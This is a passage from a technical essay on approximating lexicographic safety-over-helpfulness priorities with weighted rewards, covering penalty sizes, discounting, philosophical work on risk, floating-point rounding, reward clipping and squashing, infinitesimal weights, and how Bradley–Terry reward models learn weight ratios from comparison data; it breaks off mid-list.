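Raising the penalty lowers the value of every state outside the kernel, since failure is certain there and comes no later than T. Inside the kernel, a safe controller never incurs the penalty, so its return does not change. At some finite penalty, leaving the kernel becomes worse than staying, and raising the penalty further does not change the optimal behaviour.

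The threshold contains the factor 1/γ^T, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives T steps later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula in the paper shows that the following penalty is always sufficient:

[ (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γ^T.

With γ = 0.99 this gives:

| Longest time to failure T | Sufficient penalty, about |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 |
| 100 steps | 177 |
| 500 steps | 15,300 |
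| 1,000 steps | 2.3 million |

Some of these penalties may be larger than necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the viability kernel and the best safe return within it, and Massiani and colleagues note that designers often cannot compute this penalty. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, but they advise against very large ones in practice because these can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

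They also show that penalties are poorly suited to enforcing a non-zero limit on risk. A penalty can enforce a complete ban on failure more reliably. In their example, an agent can stay safe for no reward or take an action that brings a reward and then failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10, however, the agent always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same expected reward, so policies that break the limit are also optimal.

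*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for language models. Its method trains small models to solve mathematics and coding problems while keeping their reasoning close to that of a larger teacher model. Each token, a word or piece of a word, gets a higher score the lower the probability the teacher assigns to it. If the average score over any opening stretch of the response exceeds a limit d, the reward becomes −n, with n far above the largest task reward. The paper proves that the constraint holds with probability 1 in the limit as n goes to infinity, but it does not give a finite n that is sufficient.

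Zimmer and colleagues limit the average cost over every opening stretch of a response, because an average over the whole response lets a long text dilute one serious error. With 1,000 tokens and a limit of 0.5 on the whole-response average, a single token could have a cost of up to 500. Under their rule, the eleventh token can have a cost of at most 5.5. They also prove that no single penalty coefficient on the summed cost gives the same optimal policy as their constraint for all possible rewards and costs.

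### Delayed violations and long waits

Discounting weakens a fixed weight even if the future is certain. With γ = 0.99 and W = 1,000, a violation 500 steps away has a present weight of 1,000 × 0.99^500, or about 6.6. An agent would cause it in exchange for one extra unit of helpfulness on each of the next seven steps, worth about 6.8 today. A violation 688 steps away weighs less than a single unit of helpfulness now. For a violation 500 steps away to have a present weight of 1,000, W would have to be about 152,000.

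A lexicographic agent could discount severity in the same way and still put preventing the distant violation ahead of any gain on level 2. The violation's discounted severity would be only 0.0066, but any difference on level 1 decides the choice. Discounting would, however, lead the agent to accept two violations 70 steps from now to prevent one today. In the version of the Safety First theorem for sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues do not discount level 1. That level measures the probability of ever reaching the unsafe event, and only level 2 can lose value with delay. A reward that adds the two levels and then applies one discount factor discounts both at the same rate.

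Long waits between rewards can make a finite weight too small, even without discounting. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, imagines an agent with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on each press whose number is a power of two (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on other presses. An agent that understood these values would press blue forever, since no finite number of red rewards adds up to one blue reward.

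After press number 2^j, the next blue reward takes another 2^j presses. If that reward is 1,000,000 instead of infinite, blue is still the better choice at j = 19, when the wait is 524,288 presses. At j = 20 the wait is 1,048,576 presses, and pressing red for that long would earn 1,048,576. The agent therefore has reason to switch to red after 21 blue rewards. A larger finite reward would only delay the switch. With the same reward of 1,000,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the switch comes much sooner, when the wait reaches 1,024 presses.

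The finite-process argument does not apply here because the reward depends on how many times the agent has pressed blue. If the count is part of the state, the process has infinitely many states, and the waits have no upper limit.

The designer could let the stand-in grow, for example to 1,000,000 × 2^j on press number 2^j. Alexander replies that this writes the correct behaviour into the reward, which the designer can do only because the environment is simple enough to understand completely. He concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, since a general agent should be able to attempt tasks with incomparably large rewards. He proposes either training agents on preferences instead of numbers or using rewards from number systems that contain infinite quantities.

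Alexander's more general argument concerns an endless series of options, each significantly better than the last but all significantly worse than some option outside the series. He imagines a robotic surgeon with a list of ever worse procedures, all still significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least some fixed amount, the penalties for the procedures eventually exceed any finite penalty for death. The argument fails if the differences can shrink, since penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reach a penalty of 1 for death. Alexander objects that such scores become almost equal far along the series, so small measurement errors outweigh the real differences.

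A finite weight is also enough if the task has limited length. If the agent can press at most N times, the red button can yield at most N in total. Without discounting, a weight above N therefore makes one more blue reward outweigh any possible loss of red reward. This is the gap-and-range condition, with a gap of one blue reward and a range of N. Real systems have limited running times, and a language model's response has a maximum length, so this covers most practical cases. But the designer has to know N in advance. The necessary weight also grows in proportion to N without discounting, and exponentially with the delay with discounting.

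### Is accepting tiny risks a defect?

The threshold g/W is a failure if the goal is to reproduce the lexicographic order. Some philosophers think this goal is mistaken, because an agent that refuses every added risk cannot act sensibly.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what someone who believes in strict priority should do when an action only might violate the higher requirement. Refusing any non-zero risk would rule out almost every action, since it might, for example, break a forgotten promise. Applying the priority only when a violation is certain would leave it with no practical effect, because almost nothing is certain.

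The remaining possibility is to forbid only risks above some probability threshold and allow trade-offs below it. Huemer objects that such a rule can permit each of two independent actions but forbid doing both. With a threshold of 1%, two actions that each carry a 0.8% risk are permitted separately, but their combined risk is about 1.6%. His main example is criminal justice. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is far below the threshold, a system that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so applying the threshold to the total risk would forbid the whole system.

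Huemer also considers a threshold for the risk to each individual. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% threshold forbids shooting the person but permits destroying the city, because no inhabitant has more than a 10% chance of dying.

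He recommends a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts for W, one with probability p should count for p × W. Maximising the expected value of r = h − W·v treats risk this way. It also avoids the problem with pairs, because gains and expected violations both add up. At W = 1,000, the reward accepts a risk of just under 0.05% for a gain of 0.5. Over a million such responses, that is almost 500 expected violations for 500,000 units of helpfulness, the same exchange rate as for one response.

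In defence of strict priority, *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if they use more of the resources of decision theory. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach combines utilities on several levels with a rule for ignoring sufficiently small risks. Which risks such a rule ignores depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and a response could cause harm in ten different ways, each with a probability of one in two million. Each kind of harm falls below the cut-off, but the total risk is five times the cut-off. Smith warns that such difficulties could make the whole framework collapse. He proposes to decide which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is.

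*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* argues that absolutists can already answer their critics within orthodox expected utility theory. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider putting an upper bound on the total value of minor benefits, but argue against it. With such a bound, no number of averted headaches could outweigh a certain death, but enough of them could outweigh a small risk of death. The reward r has this structure for a single response, because h cannot exceed 1, but loses it when rewards are summed over many responses, because total helpfulness then has no upper bound.

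*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* also supports giving strict priority to avoiding the gravest harms. It uses lexicographic utilities to state the Precautionary Principle for threats such as catastrophic climate change.

A very large finite weight can have the fault that Huemer finds in strict priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions the worry that maximising expected utility gives implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous losses. At W = 1,000,000, a one-in-a-million risk of a severity-1 violation cancels the value of a perfectly helpful answer. If a violation is as bad as losing 10,000 such answers, on Huemer's view W should be 10,000, and raising it to a million makes the agent's decisions worse. Someone who wants safety to have strict priority would call that increase an improvement.

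## What rounding, clipping and squashing lose

A weight of a million also causes practical trouble. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a score with a very large term may have no digits left for a small one. Developers also often clip or squash rewards before training on them, which can undo the effect of the weight.

### Steps between stored numbers

Computers usually store a score as a floating-point number, which has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the leading binary digits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives its layout as 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 significand bits. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 significand bits. Both formats have one extra bit of precision because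 the first digit of the significand is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored.

Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the numbers that a format can store are evenly spaced. With p significand bits, the step from one to the next is

step = 2^(e − p + 1).

The number 100 lies between 2^6 and 2^7, where bfloat16 values are 2^(6 − 8 + 1), or 0.5, apart. A score of 100.2 therefore rounds to 100 and becomes equal to a score of 100. Near 1,000 the spacing is 4.

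| Format | Significand bits | Step near 100 | Step near 1,000 | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 24 | 0.0000076 | 0.000061 | 16,777,216 |
| float64 | 53 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) expresses the rounding error as the gap between the two nearest stored numbers multiplied by a fraction between −1/2 and 1/2, which depends on where the original number falls in that gap. For example, 100.2 is 40% of the way from 100 to 100.5, so it rounds to 100 and loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, whatever its size, the errors average out to zero. This doesn't happen when the weight W is large. At W = 1,000, every severity-1 response scores between −1,000 and −999. The nearest numbers in bfloat16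 are −1,000 and −996, so all these scores round to −1,000 and no longer show differences in helpfulness.

At W = 100, rounding loses some level-2 differences, but only among responses that the developer wants to avoid anyway. Severity-1 responses can score only −100, −99.5 or −99, and severity-2 responses only −200 or −199. Safe responses score between 0 and 1, where the step between possible scores is at most 0.004, so A and B still get clearly different scores.

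This holds only if safe responses score near zero, which training does not guarantee. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but affects rounding. If a network trained with W = 1,000 added 1,000 to every score, all safe responses would round to 1,000 in bfloat16, and a refusal would tie with the best possible answer even if the constant were subtracted after rounding.

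### How many levels fit

The base-N weights turn K grades into a whole number from 0 to N^K − 1. To keep every combination distinct, a format has to store all N^K of these numbers exactly. With p significand bits, it stores every whole number up to 2^p but only every second one just above that. The condition is therefore, in practice, that N^K is at most 2^p, or

K ≤ p / log₂ N.

A level with ten grades uses about 3.3 bits, so bfloat16 has room for two levels, float16 for three, float32 for seven and float64 for fifteen. Centring the scores on zero adds one bit by using the sign, but only float64 gains a level from it.

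A wide exponent range does not prevent rounding. The airline schedule with 150 pilots needed a top weight of 10^298, which is below the largest float64 number, about 1.8 × 10^308. But with scores from 0 to 99, float64's significand has enough bits for only seven pilots' scores.

The limit applies to weighted sums. Bfloat16 has 65,279 finite values, enough to give each of the 10,000 combinations of grades on four ten-grade levels its own value. But about half of bfloat16's values are fractions between −1 and 1, which a weighted sum with whole-number weights cannot equal.

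Rounding after every addition can reverse the order of two scores, whereas rounding only the finished sums can at worst tie them. For example, with four levels weighted 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, the grades (4, 0, 2, 0) should score 4,020 and beat (4, 0, 1, 9), which should score 4,019. Near 4,000, bfloat16 values are 16 apart, so after three grades the running totals of 4,020 and 4,010 both round to 4,016. Adding the last grade of 9 to the second total gives 4,025, which rounds to 4,032, so the wrong response wins. Adding in float32 and rounding only the total to bfloat16 would leave the two tied at 4,016.

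The weights that risk requires can be so large that even float32 loses some or all of the helpfulness term h. With the 20 safeguards of the earlier example, W had to exceed 1,048,576. Float32 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so a severity-1 response can have only nine levels of helpfulness. With 30 safeguards and a weight of just over a billion, the step is at least 64, and rounding removes h entirely. Float64 is precise enough to preserve h in both cases.

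### Tied scores in practice

Reward models have produced tied scores even without a deliberately large weight. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) had reward models score 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Bfloat16 left only 32 to 39 distinct scores per problem, and the top score was tied on 12% to 15% of problems. A fixed rule broke these ties in favor of the answer that came first in the list.

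Their main subject is quantization, which compresses a network's weights, here to 4 bits each, to make it cheaper to run. They treat its effect as random noise on the difference m between two scores. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the preference flips with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Small differences flip easily and large ones almost never. The formula is only an approximation. It predicted more flips than occurred in all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method that the authors tested.

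In one family of models under one method, σ ranged from 34% of the standard deviation of m in the smallest model to 10% in the largest. Shewale and colleagues did not test heavily weighted rewards. With W = 100 and severities of 0 and 1 equally common, m has a standard deviation of about 71, so if the same proportion held, σ would be about 7 even in the largest model. By their formula, a helpfulness difference of 0.5 would then flip with probability 47%, while a difference in severity would almost never flip.

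A developer who looks only at accuracy might not notice the decisions that compression changes. Compression changed 4% of one model's decisions on a benchmark, but accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better. When this model picked the best of 64 answers, the compressed and uncompressed versions chose different responses on 50.3% of problems, but the final answer differed on only 4.5%, since many candidates reached the same result. The changed choices are therefore fairly harmless in mathematics, but they would matter more if the tied responses were a refusal and a useful answer.

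Yang and colleagues found worse ties in rerankers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. One reranker converts its output to a probability, which crowds the scores of relevant passages just below 1. In bfloat16, 19 of the 100 passages for one query scored exactly 0.99609375. The model's average on a standard ranking measure could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 depending on how such ties were broken. Computing only the final step in float32 cut this variation to 1.1 points without retraining.

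For a weighted reward, the equivalent would be to have the network output severity and helpfulness separately, then add them in float32. Converting the sum to float32 after it has been rounded to bfloat16 does not recover the lost precision.

### Large constants in optimisation software

Users of optimisation software have long imitated strict priorities with large constants. *Multiple Objectives*, a section of the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, warns that weights above 10^6 can cause numerical difficulties. It also warns against weights below 10^−6, because the solver ignores differences smaller than its tolerances and may in effect ignore the whole objective. Dividing every weight by W therefore replaces weights that are too large with weights that are too small.

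Gurobi's *Avoid hiding large coefficients* recommends keeping the terms in a sum similar in size to limit rounding errors. A weighted sum that approximates a lexicographic order breaks this rule by design. In float64, for example, 10^10 + 10^−7 rounds to exactly 10^10.

Large constants also magnify the solver's tolerances. A "big-M" constraint such as x ≤ 10^6·y is meant to force x to zero when y, which should be 0 or 1, is 0. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* calls such constraints "a regular source of instability". One cause, which Renan Garcia explains in the forum thread *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), is that the solver accepts a y of up to 0.00001 as zero. An x that should have been zero could therefore be as large as 0.045 in the questioner's model, or 10 with a constant of 10^6.

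Large weights do not always cause trouble. In *Most efficient way to solve multiple objectives*, Fabio compared very large weights with optimising the objectives one after another, and the two methods sometimes gave different values for the lowest-priority variable. According to a reply in the thread, large objective coefficients often work if the rest of the problem is well scaled, and the differences are expected because optimising one objective after another allows a higher-priority objective to worsen by a small tolerance. The comparison therefore does not show that the weights caused the differences.

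Gurobi nevertheless advises users to rank objectives explicitly instead of putting big-M values in the objective. IBM's CPLEX solver also optimises each priority level in turn, as *Solving multiple objective problems* explains. According to IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems*, a purely lexicographic objective needs no weights.

### Clipping, rescaling, squashing and dropping levels

The table shows four ways of shrinking the reward h − 100·v and adds a response D with severity 2. The last row gives the largest chance of C at which a gamble between B and C still has a higher expected score than getting A for certain.

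| Response | h − 100·v | Clipped at ±10 | Divided by 100 | Sigmoid | Level 2 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (v = 0, h = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B (v = 0, h = 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C (v = 1, h = 0.95) | −99.05 | −10 | −0.9905 | about 10⁻⁴³ | −1 |
| D (v = 2, h = 0.6) | −199.4 | −10 | −1.994 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −2 |
| Accepted risk of C | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 17.7% | 0% |

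**Clipping** replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, usually to stop rare extreme values from dominating training. Here it removes the difference between severities 1 and 2 at level 1, so an agent that is going to cause a violation anyway has no reason to cause a milder one. It also removes every level 2 difference among violating responses. After clipping, the penalty for a violation is about 10, even if W is raised to 1,000. To avoid these losses, the limit has to be at least 2W, the largest penalty that occurs. Clipping only h to between 0 and 1, before adding the levels, is harmless and guarantees the range that the bound on W assumes.

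**Rescaling** the reward by 1/W gives h/W − v. This preserves the order, including the order of gambles, and floating-point numbers keep roughly the same relative precision. But it shrinks level 2 to 1/W of its size, so the difference between A and B falls from 0.5 to 0.005. This matters when another quantity has a fixed size, such as a solver's tolerance or the KL coefficient in policy training.

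**Squashing** passes the reward through a function with a limited range, here the logistic sigmoid σ. The function preserves the order of rewards but flattens at both ends. It maps 10 and 10.5 to values only 0.000018 apart, which both 16-bit formats round to 1.

The position of zero determines which level loses information. When safe responses score near zero, as in the table, level 1 loses the difference between C and D, and bfloat16 stores both scores as 0. When W = 10 and a constant of 10 is added to every score, safe responses score between 10 and 11, and level 2 loses the differences among them. Under risk, squashing also weakens the priority of level 1. No score can fall below 0, so a violation scores at most 0.67 below B, and the agent accepts a 17.7% chance of C however large W is.

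**Dropping low levels** leaves only −v. Every preference that depended on level 2 becomes a tie, so the reward no longer favors the helpful answer B over the refusal A. But no comparison is reversed, and this is the only column in which the agent accepts no risk of C. With three levels of ten grades each, dropping the lowest merges 1,000 combinations into 100 groups of ten.

### Infinitesimal weights

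It is possible to keep a single sum and still reproduce the order exactly if the lower weights are infinitesimal. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No real number fits that description, but larger number systems contain such numbers, and a computer can work with them by storing one coefficient for each power. Write η for an infinitesimal and let

r = −v + h·η.

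A, B and C then score 0.2η, 0.7η and −1 + 0.95η. The order of two such numbers depends on the largest power of η on which they differ, since η is infinitely larger than η². This is the lexicographic order in a form that allows addition and multiplication. It also ranks gambles correctly. A gamble with a 96% chance of B and a 4% chance of C has an expected score of −0.04 + 0.71η, which is below the 0.2η of a certain A. The same is true for any positive chance of C, however small.

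The mathematician Yaroslav Sergeyev introduced an infinite unit called grossone, whose reciprocal, η, is infinitesimal. *The use of Grossone in Mathematical Programming and Operations Research* (2011) applied it to penalty functions. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018), by Marco Cococcioni, Massimo Pappalardo and Sergeyev, gave ranked objectives the weights 1, η, η² and so on, and adapted the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to work with these numbers. According to Tellache and colleagues, the method was tested on four examples with at most ten objectives.

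*A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2021) proves that every lexicographic optimisation problem is equivalent to one with a single objective of this kind. That includes the disk, where no finite weight worked. Among points with real coordinates, x + y·η is largest at (1, 0), because every other point has a smaller x and an infinitesimal gain can't make up for that loss. If the coordinates could be infinitesimal too, the maximum would move to a point infinitely close to (1, 0), much as it moved with a large finite weight.

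Exact calculation can need infinitely many terms. For example, dividing 1 by 1 + η gives 1 − η + η² − η³ and so on. Fiaschi and Cococcioni therefore use fixed-length numbers, which store a leading power and a set number of coefficients. They prefer this format to variable-length numbers because it is faster and easier to build into hardware.

Cutting off the later terms causes errors on the low levels. With three terms, 1/(1 + η) becomes 1 − η + η², and multiplying this by 1 + η gives 1 + η³ in exact arithmetic instead of 1. The error is infinitely smaller than anything else in the calculation, but if two options tie on every higher level, the error determines which one ranks higher. In an example from the paper, a matrix has entries ranging from 1/η down to η. Inverting it with three terms and multiplying the result by the original leaves errors of 0.25η², only one power below the smallest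 entry. With five terms, the errors shrink to about 0.12η⁴. The paper recommends keeping a few spare terms for this reason.

Adding up K levels needs only K terms. With fewer terms, the lowest levels are lost for options with too many nonzero scores. For example, with four levels and room for three terms, options with scores (−1, 5, 3, 2) and (−1, 5, 3, 7) tie because only the first three scores are stored. Options with scores (0, 5, 3, 2) and (0, 5, 3, 7) do not tie, because the leading zero takes up no term and leaves room for the fourth score. Similarly, bfloat16 rounded away helpfulness only for responses with a violation.

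The coefficients are floating-point numbers, and their rounding errors matter more with infinitesimal weights than with finite ones. In float64, 0.1 + 0.2 exceeds 0.3 by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose two responses both have an expected severity of 0.3, but one of those figures was computed as 0.1 + 0.2. With W = 1,000, the error affects the score as much as 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ units of helpfulness would, whereas with an infinitesimal weight on helpfulness, it outweighs any difference in helpfulness.

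## What a reward model learns from lexicographic comparisons

Up to now the designer has chosen W. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such setting, because its weights come out of the data and the training procedure. The easiest case to analyse is a linear score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K,

where xᵢ is the grade of response x on level i, higher grades are better, and training adjusts only the weights. In the running example x₁ is −v, x₂ is h, and W is w₁/w₂. A real reward model is a network that computes its own features from text, so some of what follows holds only for linear scores.

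### Error-free comparisons

Suppose annotators follow the lexicographic order without mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite score difference makes a choice certain. Once the weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them all therefore lowers the loss further, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

Their ratios do settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that some linear score ranks perfectly. They proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

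w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every training comparison a score difference of at least 1. A comparison with score difference s pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−s). As the weights grow, the comparisons with the smallest differences account for nearly all of the pull, and they alone fix the final direction.

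The direction approaches its limit at a rate of only 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in the direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that no other loss in a broad family improves on this rate if the step size is fixed. Increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the rate to log t/√t, at least for the closely related exponential loss.

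For complete lexicographic data, ŵ has a simple form. Let each of K levels have N grades, from 0 to N − 1, and let every combination of grades occur. The hardest comparison for level i pairs a gain of one grade there with a loss of N − 1 grades on every lower level. A score difference of at least 1 requires

wᵢ ≥ 1 + (N − 1)(wᵢ₊₁ + … + w_K).

Working up from the lowest level gives the same base-N weights as before,

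wᵢ = N^(K−i).

Every weight sits at its own minimum, so no shorter vector meets all the requirements. Nothing here required the weights to be whole numbers.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant widens every score difference without making the ranking any more robust. The normalised margin, which is the smallest score difference divided by the length of the weight vector, removes this effect. With ten grades per level it shrinks about tenfold for each added level:

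| Levels | Weights | Length of weight vector | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10, 1 | 10.05 | 0.0995 |
| 3 | 100, 10, 1 | 100.5 | 0.00995 |
| 4 | 1,000, 100, 10, 1 | 1,005 | 0.000995 |

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam ranked every training point correctly but did not converge to the max-margin solution, which is the shortest vector in the ordinary Euclidean sense. Other training methods can favour other measures of length. Complete lexicographic data are unusual because the choice of measure makes no difference, since a vector with every weight at its minimum is the shortest by any measure that increases with each weight. Adam is still not guaranteed to find that vector.

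The slow rate matters less if the data are complete. When training starts from zero weights, every comparison counts equally, so the first step is proportional to the sum of the grade differences. On level 2, the comparisons in which level 1 differs cancel out, because in complete data, unlike incomplete data, the winner is worse on level 2 as often as it is better. That leaves the one pair in N that ties on level 1, so the first step gives level 2 exactly 1/N of the weight of level 1, which is already the max-margin ratio.

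### Lexicographic comparisons as decision lists

Learning theorists have studied the same problem under the name "decision lists". A decision list is a chain of if–then–else rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. A lexicographic comparison has this form: if the first option is better on level 1, choose it; otherwise, if the second is better on level 1, choose that; otherwise, go on to level 2.

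Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, describe a list of k rules as a weighted sum compared with a threshold, with whole-number weights of size about 2^k. Richard Beigel proved in 1994 that the weights must grow exponentially for one list, which *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (2022) defines as ODD-MAX-BIT. Its answer depends on whether the last 1 in a string of zeros and ones is in an odd or an even position, so the answers alternate from one rule to the next, as they do in a lexicographic comparison.

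A small margin also makes weights harder to learn. Winnow is an algorithm that multiplies its weights up or down after each mistake. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (Bun and Fang, 2026) gives an upper bound on its mistakes of order log d/ρ², where d is the number of attributes and ρ is the margin when the weights sum to 1. For K levels with two grades each, the weights 2^(K−i) sum to 2^K − 1, so ρ is 1/(2^K − 1). The factor 1/ρ² is 49 for three levels and about a million for ten, though Winnow may make fewer mistakes than the bound allows.

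Decision lists themselves are easy to learn, and the difficulty comes from using a weighted sum. An older algorithm by Ronald Rivest builds a list one rule at a time, and a version of it needs only on the order of k·n examples for k rules and n attributes. Klivans and Servedio instead kept the weighted sum and found that weights of roughly 2^(k^(1/3)) are enough if the sum may include products of attributes.

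Multiplying inputs together helps less in a reward model, even if the model is a network, because it scores each response separately and then subtracts the scores. It cannot multiply an input from one response by an input from the other, as the polynomials that Klivans and Servedio use can. With N grades on each of K levels, the model has to give N^K combinations distinct scores in the right order. If neighbouring scores are at least 1 apart, the best and worst are at least N^K − 1 apart. Three levels of ten grades therefore need a range of at least 999 times the smallest gap, however the network computes its scores.

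### The largest sacrifice in the data sets the ratio

Real comparison data never cover every combination, and a linear reward model learns only as much priority as the comparisons require. Suppose there are two levels and the data include tie-breaking pairs that differ by one grade on level 2 alone. These require w₂ ≥ 1. If the most extreme conflict pair gains one grade on level 1 and loses m grades on level 2, it requires w₁ ≥ 1 + m·w₂. The max-margin ratio is then

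w₁ / w₂ = m + 1.

The model ranks sacrifices of up to m grades correctly, ties at m + 1 and reverses the order beyond that. If annotators chose the safer response when it was up to three grades less helpful, the model would prefer the less safe response when the safer one was five grades less helpful. This applies when the gain on level 1 is one grade. Giving up six grades for a gain of two leads to a weight ratio of only 3.5, because the larger gain supplies part of the margin.

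Without any conflict pairs, the only constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, and the ratio of the weights is 1, so a one-for-one conflict is a tie.

The unit in which graders record helpfulness also matters. Suppose they use steps of 0.05 in the account-recovery example. A tie-breaking pair that differs by one step requires a weight of 20 on h, and the rule becomes

W = largest sacrifice of h per unit of severity in the data + 0.05.

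| Conflict pairs in the data | Learned W | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B over C (sacrifice 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A over C (sacrifice 0.75) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Every possible pair (sacrifice up to 1) | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

If the training data has no conflict pairs, the reward model gives its highest score to C, the workaround that opens other people's accounts. Adding comparisons between B and C moves B to the top, but C still scores higher than the refusal.

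Even in the last row, the weight is only just above the minimum needed when outcomes are known, which is far too small under risk. More comparisons of this kind would not help, since every response in them has a known severity. To teach the model a larger W, annotators would have to compare risks, for instance by choosing a guaranteed A over a response that gives B with probability 96% and C otherwise.

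A data set of only conflict pairs has the opposite fault. If every comparison is a gain of one grade on level 1 and a loss of m grades on level 2, the shortest weight vector that meets the requirement is proportional to (1, −m). A linear model then learns a negative weight on helpfulness, because the less helpful response won every comparison. Adding tie-breaking pairs, in which the more helpful of two equally safe responses wins, prevents this.

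*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because the log-odds diverge as a choice becomes certain. For lexicographic data, this advice favors the same pairs as the margin argument. Under weights of 4 and 1, the scores in the three-for-one conflict differ by only 1, whereas a safe, helpful answer and an unsafe, useless one are far apart, and comparing them teaches the model almost nothing.

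### When annotators make mistakes

If annotators sometimes choose the wrong response, the best score difference for a pair is finite. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives

s(x) − s(y) = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that they choose x. This is the log-odds of the choice: 2.9 at 95% agreement, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. If annotators choose the safer of two equally helpful responses 95% of the time, a linear model that matches this rate has a weight of 2.9 per unit of severity, no matter how much data the developer collects.

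The ceiling limits how much lower levels can affect the score. Two levels of ten grades each give 100 combinations, with 99 steps from worst to best. If annotators prefer the best to the worst with 99.9% probability, the two Bradley–Terry scores differ by 6.9, an average of 0.07 per step. A difference of 0.07 corresponds to a probability of 51.7%, so any Bradley–Terry score within the ceiling, linear or not, must predict nearly even preferences between neighbouring combinations on average.

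A lexicographic annotator might instead have a constant error rate, say 5%, from inattention that is unrelated to how close the options are. No Bradley–Terry score fits such an annotator. Take any three responses x, y and z, ranked in that order:

1. The annotator chooses x over y 95% of the time, so s(x) − s(y) must be ln 19, or 2.94.
2. The same holds for y and z, so s(y) − s(z) must also be 2.94.
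3. Adding the two gives s(x) − s(z) = 5.89, which corresponds to 99.7%.
4. But the annotator chooses x over z only 95% of the time.

The proof holds for any error rate strictly between 0 and 50% and for any real-valued score, so a larger network does not help. Real annotators probably err more often on close calls, a pattern Bradley–Terry can accommodate, but some of their errors likely come from inattention.

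When no score fits, the result depends on which pairs the developer collects. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) states this dependence as a proposition and shows that changing a single preference to 50/50 can make a table of preferences impossible to fit. Suppose the account-recovery example also includes response D from earlier, with severity 2 and helpfulness 0.6, so that the correct order is B, A, C, D. Suppose also that annotators compare only B with D, A with C, and C with D, with 5% errors on each pair. A network that matches all three rates gives D a score of 0, B and C 2.9, and A 5.9. The best response, B, ties with C, a violation, and ranks below A, the refusal, although annotators were 95% accurate on every pair they compared.

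Comparing all pairs equally often avoids this reversal if the network can give each response its own score. The best fit then makes each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Higher-ranked responses win more often and therefore score higher, even though no predicted probability is exactly right.

A linear score has less freedom. Take equal numbers of four kinds of comparison, each with differences of one grade and a 5% error rate:

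- better on level 1, worse on level 2, written (+,−);
- better on level 1, equal on level 2, written (+,0);
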